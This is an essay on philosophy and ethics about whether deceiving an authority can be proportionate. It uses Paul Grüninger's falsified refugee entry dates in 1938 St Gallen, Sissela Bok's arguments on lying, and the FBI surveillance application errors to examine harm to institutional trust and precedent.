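# Harm to trust and precedent in judging whether deceiving an authority is proportionate

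## What a proportionality judgment counts

Officials, doctors and private citizens sometimes deceive an authority because they expect it to do harm if it learns the truth. Their defenders usually argue that the deception is proportionate, meaning that the harm it does is not excessive relative to the harm it prevents. People disagree about which harms to count. Most count the harm to the person deceived and to others close by. Some philosophers also count the damage to an institution that can no longer trust what its own staff say, and the later deceptions that the first one encourages.

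Paul Grüninger (1891–1972) commanded the cantonal police of St Gallen, in eastern Switzerland, from 1925 to 1939. Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, and that summer growing numbers of refugees, most of them from Vienna, crossed the shallows of the Old Rhine into his canton. The Swiss government had required visas from Austrians since April. On 18 and 19 August it closed the border to refugees from Austria without visas and ordered the police to send back anyone who crossed illegally. Those who had arrived before the closure could stay, so whether a refugee was sent back could depend on the arrival date in their file.

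According to *Paul Grüninger*, a short history issued by the cantonal archive, Staatsarchiv St.Gallen, in 2022, Grüninger let in hundreds of refugees after the border closed and changed entry dates to before the closure. The history reproduces the index cards of one family, the Markowits, on which 18 August was corrected to 16 August, and presents them as possible indirect traces of the practice. Karin Fuchs's *Menschlichkeit an der Grenze* ("Humanity at the Border") explains that the backdated papers replaced those of people who had already travelled on in the files of the local Jewish refugee aid, so the total number of arrivals stayed level. Grüninger also issued official certificates of residence in St Gallen to people who did not live there. House of Switzerland's *The police commander who saved hundreds of Jews* adds that he falsified visas, ignored visas that others had forged, and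 sent official summonses to prisoners in Dachau.

Estimates of how many people Grüninger helped differ by a factor of perhaps ten. The State Archive says several hundred, and Fuchs says more than 2,000. House of Switzerland gives several hundred, but reports that Stefan Keller, the journalist and historian whose 1993 book reopened the case, puts it as high as 3,000. *Paul Grüninger*, an entry in the database of EHRI, a European Holocaust research network, says he provided forged visas to more than 3,000 refugees. That last figure looks the least reliable, because it implies that everyone he helped received forged papers, which the Swiss accounts do not claim. At his trial the prosecution proved 21 backdated entries. Grüninger himself wrote in 1954 of "many hundreds".

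By December 1938 the federal Justice and Police Department in Bern had statements about lax practice in St Gallen. Heinrich Rothmund, who ran the federal aliens police, demanded exact figures from Valentin Keel, the cantonal minister above Grüninger. Keel, who faced re-election in March, put pressure on his subordinates in turn. The cantonal government suspended Grüninger on 31 March 1939 and dismissed him on 12 May, and he lost his salary and pension. The district court then convicted him of breach of official duty and forgery of documents and fined him 300 francs. (The State Archive dates the verdict to 23 December 1940, Fuchs to early October of that year, and Keller cites a judgment dated 14 March 1941.) He never again found permanent work. The cantonal government rehabilitated him in 1993, 21 years after his death, and the district court quashed the conviction and acquitted him in 1995.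 In 1998 the cantonal parliament voted compensation, and his heirs used 1.3 million francs of it to endow a foundation.

### Who deceived whom

Deception means intentionally causing, or trying to cause, a false belief, whether by words, documents, acts or misleading silence. A lie is narrower, and the philosopher Sissela Bok defines it as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to mislead the hearer. The legal scholars Alexander and Sherwin (2003) draw nearly the same distinction in *Deception in Morality and Law*, and illustrate it with a story in which Saint Athanasius deceives his persecutors without lying. They did not recognise him and asked him where Athanasius was. He answered that the man was not far away, and they hurried on.

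Grüninger lied in writing when he put false entry dates on official forms. He also filled the places of departed refugees so that the totals looked unchanged. This is better described as deception by arrangement, since it would have misled a reader in Bern who looked only at the totals.

An authority is a person or body entitled, or claiming to be entitled, to direct others and to receive true reports from them. An agent is someone who acts or reports on an institution's behalf. Grüninger served two authorities, which complicates the question of whom he deceived. The federal government made the refugee rules, but only the cantons had the police to enforce them, and those police answered to cantonal ministers, as Yad Vashem's *The Problem and the Documents* explains. Bern therefore depended on reports from officers it did not employ. Keel, the minister who employed Grüninger, seems to have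 known a good deal. According to *Justice for Captain Paul Grüninger*, a study of the conviction and rehabilitation, Grüninger acted largely with Keel's tacit knowledge and used the leeway that ambiguous law gave him. Keller (2015), in *Die Beziehungen zwischen SIG und Paul Grüninger*, a report for the Swiss Federation of Jewish Communities, quotes the court's findings that Grüninger neither sought nor received any personal advantage, and that he could to some extent think himself covered by his chief's attitude. House of Switzerland still calls Keel's role unclear. The safest reading is that Grüninger deceived the federal authorities, and that his immediate superior knew at least part of what he was doing.

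Others in the case acted differently from Grüninger. Alfons Eigenmann, a border guard, met the Kreutner family at the river on 29 November 1938 and took them home instead of turning them back. He disobeyed an order, but disobedience alone deceives no one. Sidney Dreifuss, who ran the Jewish refugee aid in St Gallen, did enter false dates, and told investigators in March 1939 that he had done so with misgivings and at Grüninger's instigation. But Dreifuss worked for a private charity. An institution expects that outsiders may mislead it, so it posts guards and demands papers. It can't easily check the guards in the same way. An agent who deceives his own institution undermines its means of catching outsiders' lies, and Grüninger was one of the people Bern relied on to find out whether a refugee's date of entry was true.

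### The short tally and the long one

Proportionality is one of several tests that a deception might have to pass to be justified. Necessity requires that no less harmful act would have prevented the same harm. Last resort requires that the deceiver had first tried, or had good reason to rule out, every option that didn't involve deception.

A proportionality judgment counts the harm that Grüninger prevented in favor of his deception. The rescue figures make that harm look easier to measure than it is, because he prevented it partly by disobeying and partly by deceiving. Had he opened the border and reported every entry truthfully, the refugees who crossed that week would still have been in Switzerland, but Bern would presumably have stopped him sooner and might have expelled the people he had let in. The false dates provided time and legal cover. Nobody can say how many of the several hundred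 owed their safety to the falsification, though the number is surely above the 21 proved in court. What awaited those sent back was also uncertain in 1938, but the danger was serious. On the night of 9 November, a gang in Vienna had beaten Jakob Kreutner until they thought he was dead.

Someone who counts only immediate harm, to the person deceived and to others directly affected, would count several harms against the deception. Officials in Bern held false beliefs about who had entered and when, and could not enforce their rule. It is debatable whether thwarting that rule was a harm at all, but counting it as one makes little difference to the judgment. Before 1940, private charities in Switzerland had to pay for the refugees' support. Keller notes that Jewish welfare bodies, drawing on a community of fewer than 20,000 people, paid 69 million of the 102 million francs that relief organisations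 spent on refugees in the Nazi years. Dreifuss had to answer to investigators, and Grüninger's daughter broke off her studies in Lausanne to help support the family. These harms were real, and some fell on people who had not chosen them, but they are plainly not excessive when weighed against the return of even a few dozen people to the Third Reich.

The long tally includes all of this and adds two kinds of harm. Harm to reliance is the loss an institution suffers when it can no longer act on its agents' word without checking. Precedent harm is the harm done by later deceptions that an earlier one prompts or is used to justify.

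| Entry | Short tally | Long tally | How well anyone can size it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refugees not sent back | yes | yes | Several hundred at least; the share owed to false dates is unknown |
| Bern's false beliefs about entries | yes | yes | 21 entries proved; the true number is higher |
| Costs to relief funds, Dreifuss and the Grüninger family | yes | yes | Partly documented |
| Harm to reliance | no | yes | The checks of 1939 are documented; how long distrust lasted is not |
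| Precedent harm | no | yes | No imitator identified; no end date |

Some of the harm to reliance is documented. During the 1939 investigation, the authorities drew up a questionnaire for refugees to record afresh the entries whose handling looked irregular. Fuchs reproduces one. Each form was extra work that arose because the authorities no longer trusted the file. The philosopher G. J. Warnock, whom Alexander and Sherwin quote, held that the suspicion that people may be planting false beliefs does more harm than the false beliefs themselves. Correcting all 21 dates would therefore not solve the problem, since every other date from St Gallen would now be open to doubt.

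Grüninger's deception may account for only part of that doubt. Federal officials had received conflicting reports from the border since early August, before the closure, and they knew that some cantons disliked their orders. Grüninger himself had told them at a conference of police directors on 17 August that turning the refugees away was inhumane, and that people refused at the border would come in secretly and escape all control. A Bern official who checked St Gallen's figures more closely in 1939 might have done so after that speech even without the deception.

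Saly Mayer, president of the Federation of Jewish Communities, considered the longer-term effects of the case while it was happening. In December 1938 he wrote in his notebook that, to help thousands, one could not let individuals spoil the work, and on 30 December he noted that Rothmund should intervene with Grüninger. Keller, who reports both notes from a biography of Mayer, treats them as nearly settling an old dispute over whether the Federation had complained about Grüninger. Mayer was worried partly about money. He probably also feared that irregular entries in one canton could end the federal police's tolerance, on which the relief effort depended. If he was right, Grüninger's short tally left out refugees elsewhere whom a harsher federal government would have refused. Nobody has shown that he was right, but his fear was not foolish.

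Precedent harm is harder still to estimate. It covers the deceiver's own later lies as well as other people's, and Jeremy Bentham, again in Alexander and Sherwin's account, warned that even a slight lie makes the next one easier. Oddly, in this case the authorities now promote the precedent. The Local's *Swiss hailed for saving Jews from Holocaust* (2014) reports that Grüninger's daughter unveiled a plaque to him at the St Gallen police headquarters. At the ceremony Fredy Fässler, the canton's police and justice chief, said that Grüninger "should be an example to us all". An officer who copied him in a similar emergency would be doing good, and it would be perverse to count that as a harm. The harm comes from officers who follow his example for a worse cause, or who misjudge their emergency. Estimating it would require knowing how many such officers there will be and how many of them would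 have lied without the example.

### Why the added harms go missing

When Grüninger explained himself in the 1950s, he described the arrivals, the cries of mothers and children and the suicide attempts, and then asked: "how could I have concerned myself with mere bureaucracy and numbers?" His question shows how harm to trust and precedent can be left out of the judgment. The refugees stood in front of him, while the harm to trust would come later and affect many officials slightly, some of whom he might never meet. That harm would also occur mostly if he were found out, which people who falsify files usually don't expect. Bok thinks it is a mistake to weigh a lie in isolation, and holds that liars tend to overrate the immediate benefit and underrate the remote damage to trust.

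Institutions have the opposite bias, toward overstating the harm. The St Gallen government dismissed Grüninger partly because it would not accept breaches of official principles by its highest police officer, according to *Justice for Captain Paul Grüninger*. That is a concern about reliance and precedent, but the government also wanted to avoid public discussion of what one of its own ministers had done. An embarrassed authority can describe its embarrassment as damage to trust, and outsiders will struggle to prove it wrong because such damage is so hard to measure. This difficulty is a reason to be cautious about large estimates as well as estimates of zero.

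One response is to ignore the added harms as negligible, because a single officer's false dates could hardly shift the trust between Bern and the cantons. Another is to count them as one harm among others, with whatever size and probability the evidence supports. A third is to hold that they outweigh whatever good a particular deception does, because institutions protect so many people and depend so heavily on honest reports from within. On that view, Grüninger's deception was wrong, as the corrupt official's was, which is a strong reason to doubt the view.

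Grüninger's case does not show whether to count or ignore the added harms, because he helped hundreds of people and his deception is proportionate either way. The choice matters when the stakes are lower. Suppose an officer backdates one form to spare a stranger an undeserved fine. That small kindness may not justify the deception if the added harms count, though it would if they were negligible.

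## Sissela Bok on the cumulative costs of lying

Sissela Bok, a Swedish-born philosopher who taught medical ethics at Harvard, made the best-known argument for counting damage to trust, even against a small kindness such as backdating a stranger's form. She published *Lying: Moral Choice in Public and Private Life* in 1978, a few years after Watergate and the Vietnam War. She was mainly concerned with professionals, especially doctors, who deceived people for what they thought were good reasons.

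### The presumption against lying

Bok starts from how much people depend on what others tell them. Fullinwider, in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, retells her thought experiment about a world in which telling the truth was not the common practice. Nobody could rely on anything they heard or read, so they would have to find out everything first-hand. They could not learn how to do that, because pupils have to believe their textbooks before they can test them. Whatever people want to do with their lives, they need most others to be truthful most of the time.

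A selfish reader could accept all this and still lie, since an occasional liar in a mostly honest society benefits from other people's honesty and also gains from lying. Bok answers that this is unfair. Liars need other people to keep telling the truth, because otherwise nobody would believe the lie, yet they can give no reason why they alone should be exempt. WWURA's *Lying*, a short review on a Western Washington University website, quotes her remark that liars prefer a "free-rider" status. On this account, people benefit from the practice of telling the truth and so owe their share in maintaining it, even when nobody would ever discover the lie.

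She also compares the liar's view of a lie with the victim's. People who are considering a lie readily find good reasons for it, while people who discover that someone has lied to them seldom accept that there were any. *Perspective of the Deceived* (Lee, 2010), a page of extracts for students, quotes her explanation that victims cannot tell which lies are trivial and so become wary of all deception. They also resent losing control over which choices they leave to others. The same person can hold both views. In her lecture *The Burden of Deceit in Public Life*, Bok (2006) said that most people value truthfulness more highly in others than in their own choices.

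Bok concludes that there is a strong initial presumption against lying, which she calls the principle of veracity. Lies need a justification that truthful statements do not. Because the presumption can be overcome, her position is milder than that of Immanuel Kant, who held that the duty to be truthful has no exceptions. It is stricter than simply weighing consequences, which involves no initial presumption against lying. In the lecture she applies similar reasoning to deceit without lies, such as false passports or an official's silence about something citizens have a right to know. The presumption clearly applies to Paul Grüninger's false entry dates. By the same reasoning, it also applies to his trick of filling departed refugees' places in the files.

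The thought experiment compares a mostly honest society with one that has hardly any honesty, but nobody deciding whether to tell a particular lie faces that choice. Bok still has to show that ordinary lies, told for decent reasons, move a society some distance toward the worse one.

### The hidden risks

*Authority, Lies, and War* (DeCosse, 2006), an article on the American case for invading Iraq, quotes a passage from the 1999 edition of *Lying* in which Bok names the "most serious miscalculation" people make about lies. They weigh the costs and benefits of one lie as an isolated case, and then favor it if the benefits seem greater. She repeated the point almost word for word in 2006, replacing "miscalculation" with "mistake". People can make this mistake even when they estimate the costs and benefits of the single lie correctly. An officer who backdates a stranger's form may be right that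 the stranger gains more than the fines office loses, but still have ignored the lie's effects beyond that case.

Bok says people overlook three "hidden risks" when they consider lying. One is to the liars themselves, and she thinks it is the hardest for them to see. They overestimate their own good will and their chances of escaping detection, and so underestimate what exposure would do to their reputation. If they do escape, they tend to find more lies necessary and fewer of them wrong, until they have trouble telling a lie from a half-truth. Another risk is to the liar's institution or profession. When the public catches one journalist or official in a deception, it becomes less willing to believe the others. The risk most remote from people's calculations is to trust more generally. She describes three ways a lie can spread distrust, which she calls imitation, preventive duplicity and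 retaliation after the fact.

Bok does not work through the routes one by one, but the Swiss case can illustrate them. Suppose word had spread in 1939 that the St Gallen police falsified dates. Officers in another canton might have begun to do the same. Federal officials might have misled the cantons about when they were coming to inspect, to prevent further falsification. A canton that found out might have hidden its figures from Bern in return. None of these reactions is on record. Even without a real deception, federal officials who merely suspected the cantons would have had the same motive to mislead them. This is one reason Bok thinks loose accusations of lying do damage of their own, since they make it easier to conclude that everyone lies.

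A lie damages a profession's reputation or general trust only if somebody discovers or suspects it, but liars can lose their scruples without anyone noticing, and those who get away with lying are the most likely to. An agent who wants to include these hidden risks in a proportionality judgment should therefore multiply the damage to trust by the chance of exposure, but count the change in their own habits whether or not the lie is exposed. Overconfidence can make the agent underestimate the damage to trust. An officer who puts the chance of exposure at one in a hundred when it is really one in five will count only a twentieth of the expected damage. The authorities in Bern had statements about lax practice in St Gallen within about four months of the border closure.

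Bok's clearest example of a liar who misjudged the risk of exposure is President Eisenhower. After Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane 1,300 miles inside their territory in May 1960, he authorised a spokesman to say it had been on a weather mission. Nikita Khrushchev then published a photograph of the captured pilot. Eisenhower had to admit the truth, Khrushchev walked out of the Paris summit, and Eisenhower later said he had not realised "how high a price we would pay for that lie". Some of the damage surely came from the flight itself, which would have angered Khrushchev however honestly Washington had described it. The episode is therefore better evidence that liars misjudge the risk of exposure than of how much harm a lie does.

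### A burden like disease

In 2006 Bok borrowed a model from public health. *The Global Burden of Disease*, edited by Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez, adds up what different diseases and disabilities take from human life spans, then estimates how much of the total comes from risk factors such as tobacco, poor sanitation and unsafe sex. Bok suggested thinking about deceit in public life the same way, as a load on a whole community to which many practices contribute. A public health official who wants to reduce lung disease studies smoking rather than the effect of one cigarette. Whether one lie adds anything to the total is a real but separate question.

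She illustrates the idea with the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed between 50 and 100 million people. The United States was at war, and Woodrow Wilson's administration had used new laws to silence its critics. Newspapers stayed cheerful, and according to the writer John M. Barry, whom Bok quotes, no national official ever publicly acknowledged the danger. Citizens came to doubt official statements just when they needed guidance, and deceit and disease made each other worse. Bok thinks free criticism might have saved thousands of lives, though this is a guess. She concedes that Wilson, as far as she can tell, never lied outright about the epidemic. His administration's censorship and silence probably did more damage than any particular falsehood.

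The comparison is useful because it moves attention from the single lie to the practice of lying, but it does not provide a way to measure the harm. Epidemiologists can measure blindness and malaria both in years of healthy life lost, and can compare smokers with non-smokers. Nobody has a unit for lost trust, or a society free of deceit to use as a control. Tobacco also has no equivalent of the lie that saves a life, whereas a full account of deceit in Switzerland in 1938 would have to count the benefits of Grüninger's false dates. Even a good estimate of the total harm would mostly help people who make rules, such as a legislature or a medical association. An officer would learn from it that the practice is harmful, but would still have to decide whether to falsify the form in front of him.

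### Three arguments, one entry

Bok makes three arguments that are easy to read as one, about cumulative harm, liars' biased judgment, and free-riding. Only cumulative harm adds to a tally of harms. If deception by agents makes institutions less able to rely on their staff, or prompts further lies, those are losses to somebody, and a proportionality judgment should include them at whatever size the evidence supports.

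The argument about bias gives someone considering a lie a reason to distrust his own estimates, but it doesn't identify a new harm. Because liars overrate the good they do, he should lower his estimate of the benefit, raise his estimate of the chance of exposure, and ask someone without a stake in the matter to check both. If that person agrees with his estimates, he doesn't need to adjust them further for bias. Similarly, someone who has already estimated the damage to trust impartially should not raise that figure because liars usually underrate it, since that would count the same point twice.

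The objection to free-riding is about fairness, so it would apply even to a lie that harmed nobody, stayed secret and left the liar's character unchanged. Avoiding free-riding is a separate condition that a deception must meet, much like necessity, rather than a factor to be weighed by degree.

Grüninger does not clearly fail that condition. Bok's free rider lies for gain, and even the court that convicted Grüninger accepted that he did not. He did exploit other officers' honesty, since Bern would not have believed his dates if police forces everywhere had been inventing them. But he could have accepted that any officer facing the same refugees should do the same, in which case he was not claiming a special privilege. Fullinwider draws a similar line, arguing that justified liars, unlike free riders, act on reasons that would survive being made public.

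### The three-step test and the lies that pass it

Bok proposes three steps for someone who believes a lie will serve a good purpose. They should first ask whether they could achieve the same aim without deception. They should then set out the moral reasons that might excuse or justify the lie, along with the arguments against it. Finally, they should ask how a public of reasonable persons would respond to those reasons. In Fullinwider's fuller version, liars consult their own conscience, then friends and colleagues, and then "persons of all allegiances", whose outlook and experience differ from theirs. The people they ask are meant to correct the liar's bias. Fullinwider cites the book's example of a headhunter who invented unflattering rumours about job candidates to see how their referees reacted. She was proud of the method but had never imagined a rival using it on her.

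The officer with the backdated form probably fails at the first step, because he could decline to report the offence or write to the fines office in support of the stranger. If either would work, the lie is unjustified, and there is no need to estimate the damage to trust. Many low-stakes cases can therefore be decided without weighing the hidden risks. Those risks matter when honest means have failed and the benefit is still modest.

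Bok most readily allows lies to persecutors who are searching for their victims, and sees "no problem in defending openly a policy" of telling such lies. She also accepts stratagems in war, most clearly in national self-defence, much as she accepts that war may call for violence. She merely excuses some other deceptions. Margaret Armstrong was seven when her father stood trial for poisoning her mother. He was hanged, and for 73 years she told anyone who asked that her mother had died of food poisoning and that her father had fallen and broken his neck. Bok thinks this "surely excusable", because Armstrong began as a child trying to survive and the public had no right to the facts. But she adds that it was a heavy burden for Armstrong, who feared discovery until she was 80.

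Bok is much more suspicious of officials who invoke a crisis. A review of *Lying* in The New York Review of Books in June 1978 describes her treatment of Lyndon Johnson, who campaigned in 1964 as the candidate of peace while his officials prepared to escalate the war in Vietnam. She acknowledges that candour might have lost him votes, that his opponents might have distorted the plans, and that the plans were not yet final and there was little time to explain them. She still rejects the deception, arguing that a democratic government cannot deceive people for their own sake unless they have genuinely consented to deceit. The public can give such consent, for example by agreeing to the use of unmarked police cars without knowing which cars they are. She is equally wary of the idea that enemies have no right to the truth, because people who believe it stop looking for alternatives to lying and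 start using their low opinion of those they deceive to justify anything.

### Testing a lie that has to stay secret

Grüninger could not have carried out Bok's test in full. If he had consulted people of all allegiances, one of them might have told Heinrich Rothmund's federal aliens police, and the refugees would have suffered. Whether a covert act can pass a test of publicity depends on what has to be public.

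The strictest version of Bok's publicity test would require the agent to disclose the act itself. Every lie would fail that test, even a lie to a murderer at the door. Bok cannot mean this, since she approves of lying to persecutors. She writes about openly defending a policy, and a policy can be public while each lie told under it stays secret. Persecutors may know that householders will lie to them about fugitives and still not know which houses to search.

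An official inside an institution is in a harder position than the householder. The persecutors never relied on the householder's word, so they lose little when they learn that householders lie. Bern, however, relied on St Gallen's entry dates. If the canton had announced that its officers would falsify dates for people fleeing persecution, Bern would have checked every date and the false ones would have protected nobody. An agent's deception works only while the institution believes its agents are honest. An insider's lie will therefore usually fail a test that requires the policy of lying to be public, however good the cause.

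A third version is hypothetical. *Test to Determine Whether One Should Lie*, a teaching page, adapts the test for counsellors, who are to ask how the public would react if it knew they had chosen to lie in the circumstances. Fullinwider also allows a hypothetical test, and a defence after the fact, when consultation is impossible. A covert act can pass a hypothetical test because the agent only has to imagine that the public knows, and need not ask whether the deception would still have worked. Grüninger's reasons look strong enough to pass. He had already argued openly against sending refugees back, without changing the policy.

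This leniency leaves the agent to run the test alone, in imagination, with all the bias that Bok wanted other people to correct. The check gets weaker as disclosure gets more dangerous. An agent can recover some of it by confiding in one person who has no stake in the outcome, or by writing down the reasons at the time for others to judge later, but both are poor substitutes for a hostile questioner. Real audiences don't settle the matter either, since the same district court that convicted Grüninger of falsifying refugees' entry dates acquitted him in 1995. Bok's public has to be reasonable, and an agent who imagines it honestly should include the federal official who relied on the file as well as the refugee whose date was on it.

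### Objections from everyday deception and from privacy

David Nyberg defended deception as a normal part of life in *The Varnished Truth* (1993). According to Allen's *Lying to Protect Privacy* (1999), he called it "a workaday attribute of practical intelligence" and stressed its part in civility, parenting, friendship, altruism and police work. Allen also cites a study in which college students reported lying in about one in three of their social interactions, and people outside college in about one in five. If people lie this often and society still functions, trust may be much sturdier than Bok's thought experiment suggests.

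Bok could reply that a common habit can still be harmful, as smoking was. She also argues that accepting one kind of deception leads people to accept others. In the example that The New York Review of Books picks out, doctors who deceive patients with harmless placebos come to accept deception in experiments as well. That is plausible but not certain. Her better reply is that much everyday deception occurs where nobody acts on the words. A visitor who heard a servant say that the lady was "not at home" was not misled and lost nothing. However, this reply narrows her claim, because it makes the harm of a lie depend on how far people rely on it. Lying in itself becomes less important than lying where people depend on what they are told, as they do with police files on dates of entry. Nyberg's examples from friendship and family life do not justify an agent in falsifying those files.

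Allen's own objection concerns officials who lie about their private lives. Bok holds that such lies turn even a rightfully private subject into a public concern. Her examples include Boris Yeltsin's concealment of a heart attack between the two rounds of the 1996 Russian election and Bill Clinton's denials about Monica Lewinsky. Allen agrees that trust is vital, but she disagrees that trust in government depends on officials never lying to protect their privacy. She argues that people understand lies about sex and discount them. Clinton's approval ratings stayed high after he admitted the deceit. In a 1998 poll, 49 per cent of respondents thought a president would be justified in lying to protect his family's privacy, and 46 per cent thought not.

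This evidence is weaker than it looks. Approving of a president's work is different from believing what he says, and a lie that 46 per cent of the public rejects does not easily pass Bok's test. The discounting may itself be a loss, because if everyone expects officials to deny affairs, an official who has had none can't clear his name by saying so. Bok could add that Clinton could have stayed silent, but Allen answers that a refusal to reply often works as a confession. Allen does not defend Clinton's conduct, and she says that truth-telling is better especially in institutions where people need a high degree of trust and loyalty. That view puts her close to Bok on an agent who falsifies official records.

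One of Allen's suggestions does count against Bok's list of hidden risks. She thinks that the officials who investigated Clinton and published the intimate details may have harmed public trust as much as his lies did, or more. If that is right, anyone who counts the harm a deception does to trust must also count the harm that an honest answer, or the demand for one, would have done. In St Gallen, this means asking how much refugees, and the Swiss who sheltered them, would have trusted a police force that recorded every arrival correctly and then marched people back across the Rhine.

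## How deception damages an institution's reliance on its agents

Refugees who reached St Gallen hoped the cantonal police would treat them decently. Federal officials in Bern needed the police to record accurate dates, because they used those dates to decide who could stay in Switzerland. The officials could rely on the files without liking the force or knowing anything about Paul Grüninger. His false dates may well have strengthened the refugees' trust in the police while making the files unreliable for Bern.

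### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trust is an attitude toward people who we hope will be trustworthy, and trustworthiness is a property they may or may not have. Either can exist without the other, since people trust swindlers and suspect honest strangers. We also usually trust people only to do particular things. Federal officials could sensibly have trusted Grüninger to investigate a burglary but not to enforce a border closure that he had called inhumane.

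A trustworthy person is competent to do what others trust them to do, and willing to do it. Philosophers disagree about whether the reason for that willingness matters. Some think any dependable motive is enough, including fear of dismissal. Annette Baier thought that trust involves counting on the other person's goodwill, which explains why people feel betrayed when someone they trusted lets them down. Katherine Hawley contrasts this with a shelf that gives way under a vase (*The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The owner relied on the shelf, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by it.

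An institution often does not need to settle this dispute, because a date that an officer enters correctly out of fear is as useful to it as one he enters correctly out of loyalty. The security writer Bruce Schneier suggests calling this impersonal kind of trust "confidence" and the behaviour that earns it "compliance".

An institution relies on an agent's report when it acts on the report without checking it. (Many philosophers use "reliance" more broadly, for planning on something happening, whether or not one also checks.) In this narrow sense, an institution can rely on agents it distrusts if checking them is more trouble than their occasional false reports. It can also trust an agent without relying on them, as when a bank requires a second signature alongside that of a manager whom everybody there trusts. Trust and reliance are still connected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia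 of Philosophy, beyond some threshold, the more people monitor and constrain someone, the less they trust them.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *What makes a Good Auditor?* that lowering trust is not always harmful. Trust is valuable to the people who place it only if they place it well, and trust in the untrustworthy mainly benefits those who exploit it. She gives the example of the investors who gave their money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Mistrust can also be misplaced, as when parents refused the MMR vaccine and exposed children to measles. In her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she said that "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life" and that people should aim to trust the trustworthy and refuse trust to the rest.

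Her point implies that a proportionality judgment should count only the loss of warranted trust, meaning trust in people who are in fact trustworthy in the matter at hand. If Bern stopped believing St Gallen's dates after learning they were false, its suspicion was accurate, and the falsification had already made its earlier trust unwarranted. Suspicion that spread to officers who had never falsified anything would be a further loss.

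### What happens after exposure

A deceiver loses credibility, and American criminal law gives that loss formal consequences. In *Giglio v. United States* (1972), the US Supreme Court ordered a new trial for a man convicted largely on an accomplice's word. One prosecutor had promised not to prosecute the accomplice, but the colleague who tried the case, apparently unaware of this, told the jury that there had been no promise. The Court held that the prosecution must disclose evidence bearing on the credibility of a witness whose reliability may decide the verdict, and that one prosecutor's promise bound the whole government.

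American courts and prosecutors have since applied the duty to police officers who testify, although that case did not involve police dishonesty. If a department has caught an officer lying, the prosecution may have to tell the defence, whose lawyer can then raise the lie in front of a jury. Some prosecutors stop calling such officers as witnesses, and an officer who cannot testify is of limited use in making arrests. The officer's reason for lying may influence a jury, but a good motive does not by itself remove the duty to disclose. Under such a rule, a lawyer defending a burglar might have questioned Grüninger about his refugee files, and even a jury that admired him for falsifying them could have wondered whether he would falsify other records for a cause he thought good.

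The Giglio rule attaches doubt to one named officer, but elsewhere doubt spreads to colleagues. O'Neill complains that commentators take a striking case, such as Enron's auditors, and suggest that everyone in the profession is equally untrustworthy. She distinguishes attitudes towards a profession, which polls measure, from judgments about a particular member, which can respond to evidence. In a 2007 British poll, 90 per cent of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18 per cent said the same of journalists, but someone who has little trust in journalists may have good reason to believe a particular reporter.

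O'Neill goes further and argues that one agent's conduct could not, in principle, demonstrate whether others in similar posts are trustworthy. That is right, but one agent's conduct can still be weak evidence, because colleagues often share the same training, supervisors and temptations, and sometimes they saw what was happening. After a deception is exposed, a superior can reasonably doubt them a little more, but not as much as the person who lied.

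The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had to decide how far such doubt should extend. The court authorises surveillance of suspected foreign agents and normally hears only the government's side, so its judges depend heavily on what the FBI tells them. Between October 2016 and September 2017 it approved four successive applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC*, the Justice Department's inspector general reported on 9 December 2019 that the first application contained seven significant inaccuracies and omissions, and that the renewals contained ten more errors. For example, the first application did not mention that another US agency had approved Page as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013. The inspector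 general also found that an FBI lawyer had altered an email from that agency to make it appear to say that Page was not a source.

The court responded more narrowly to the alteration than to the wider pattern of errors. According to the U.S. government's *Response to the Court's Order Dated December 17, 2019* (2020), the judges ordered the government on 5 December to list every other matter involving the lawyer. On 17 December Judge Rosemary Collyer wrote that the frequency of unsupported and omitted facts in the Page applications called into question whether information in other FBI applications was reliable. She gave the government until 10 January to explain how it would make the FBI's statements accurate, and why the judges should regard applications as reliable in the meantime.

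Collyer had reasons to look beyond one lawyer. Nobody had told the responsible Justice Department lawyers about the first application's seven problems before the last renewal, so the errors remained through three renewals. But most of them were not proven deceptions, and the inspector general attributed them mainly to the investigating team's failure to share relevant information with those lawyers. The case is good evidence that a court can lose confidence in what a whole agency tells it, but it cannot show how much of that loss a single deliberate falsehood would have caused.

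Checking applications then took more work. The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, promised twelve changes to the application process, and the FBI referred to "40-plus corrective actions" overall, according to The Hill's *Surveillance court orders FBI to review errors in wiretap applications* (2020). Informants' handlers had to confirm what applications said about their sources, and agents and supervisors had to re-verify old facts at each renewal. David Kris, an adviser appointed by the court, thought the changes were insufficient, and Judge James Boasberg agreed that the FBI needed to do more. From March 2020, Boasberg required each new application to come with a statement that it fairly reflected any information that might cast doubt on it.

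FBI procedures required each application to have a file supporting every fact in it. An audit of 29 other applications found that none did, and a later audit identified another 179 with incomplete files. The FBI also built new software to manage its applications and reported to the court on its progress. In May 2023 it asked to stop reporting, arguing that reports every 90 days contained "little substantive information". The judges insisted on reports until the system was in full use, and updates were still arriving in 2024. The investigation of one man had led to more than four years of extra work, though the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse does not give its cost.

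Checks still require reliance, because somebody has to believe the handler who confirms an informant's record or the supervisor who signs a checklist. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, excerpted by the University of Cambridge, O'Neill observes that even elaborate safeguards against betrayal must finally rest on trust. An institution that loses confidence in one agent's word therefore has to rely on somebody else's, which usually takes extra work or money. The new arrangement may be safer, because two people now have to lie or make a mistake for it to fail.

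An institution may also withdraw discretion from all its agents. The political scientist Russell Hardin, whom Schneier quotes, wrote that trust "involves giving discretion to another to affect one's interests". The surveillance court's rules required every material fact but did not define "material", so agents had to decide what the judges needed to know. The revised form contained a checklist and told agents to err on the side of disclosure. The change was probably reasonable given what the auditors later found in the files, but it applied equally to careful and careless agents, including those who had no part in the Carter Page case.

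Other withdrawals of discretion are harder to defend. Suppose the fines office catches the officer who backdated a form for a stranger, and responds by taking away every officer's power to cancel a fine. Later drivers with equally undeserved fines will have to pay them, and will probably never learn that the officer's kindness to someone else led to the change. Rules that replace judgment can also make the work worse. O'Neill describes performance systems in which people watch "the boxes and not the patient", and others that give staff perverse incentives.

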